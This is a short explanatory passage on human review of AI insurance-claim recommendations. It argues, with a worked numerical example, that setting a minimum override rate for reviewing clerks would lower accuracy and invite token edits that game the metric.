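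### Why a target override rate would backfire

Neither the ICO's guidance on human review nor Article 14 sets a target acceptance or override rate. The ICO does mention keeping risk within "target levels", and its toolkit asks organisations to document target accuracy rates, but neither is an override quota.

A quota would be a mistake because the right number of overrides depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the insurer required clerks to override at least 10% of recommendations, Reviewer A, who made 59 overrides in 1,000 claims, would need another 41. Only ten of the 941 recommendations A accepted were wrong, so if A chose the extra overrides at random, nearly all of them would replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Final accuracy would fall from 97.1% to about 93%, which is worse than the AI alone. If the insurer improved the AI so that it was right 99% of the time, clerks would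 have to reject at least 90 correct recommendations in every 1,000 to meet the quota.

Clerks would more likely look for overrides that do little harm. If the insurer counts edits as overrides, a clerk could change a payment from 900 euros to 899. The override rate would reach 10%, but the manager would lose one of the few signs of what clerks think of the recommendations.

A minimum detection rate for planted errors, like the one for airport screeners, is harder to meet with token changes, but the insurer would also have to limit false rejections.
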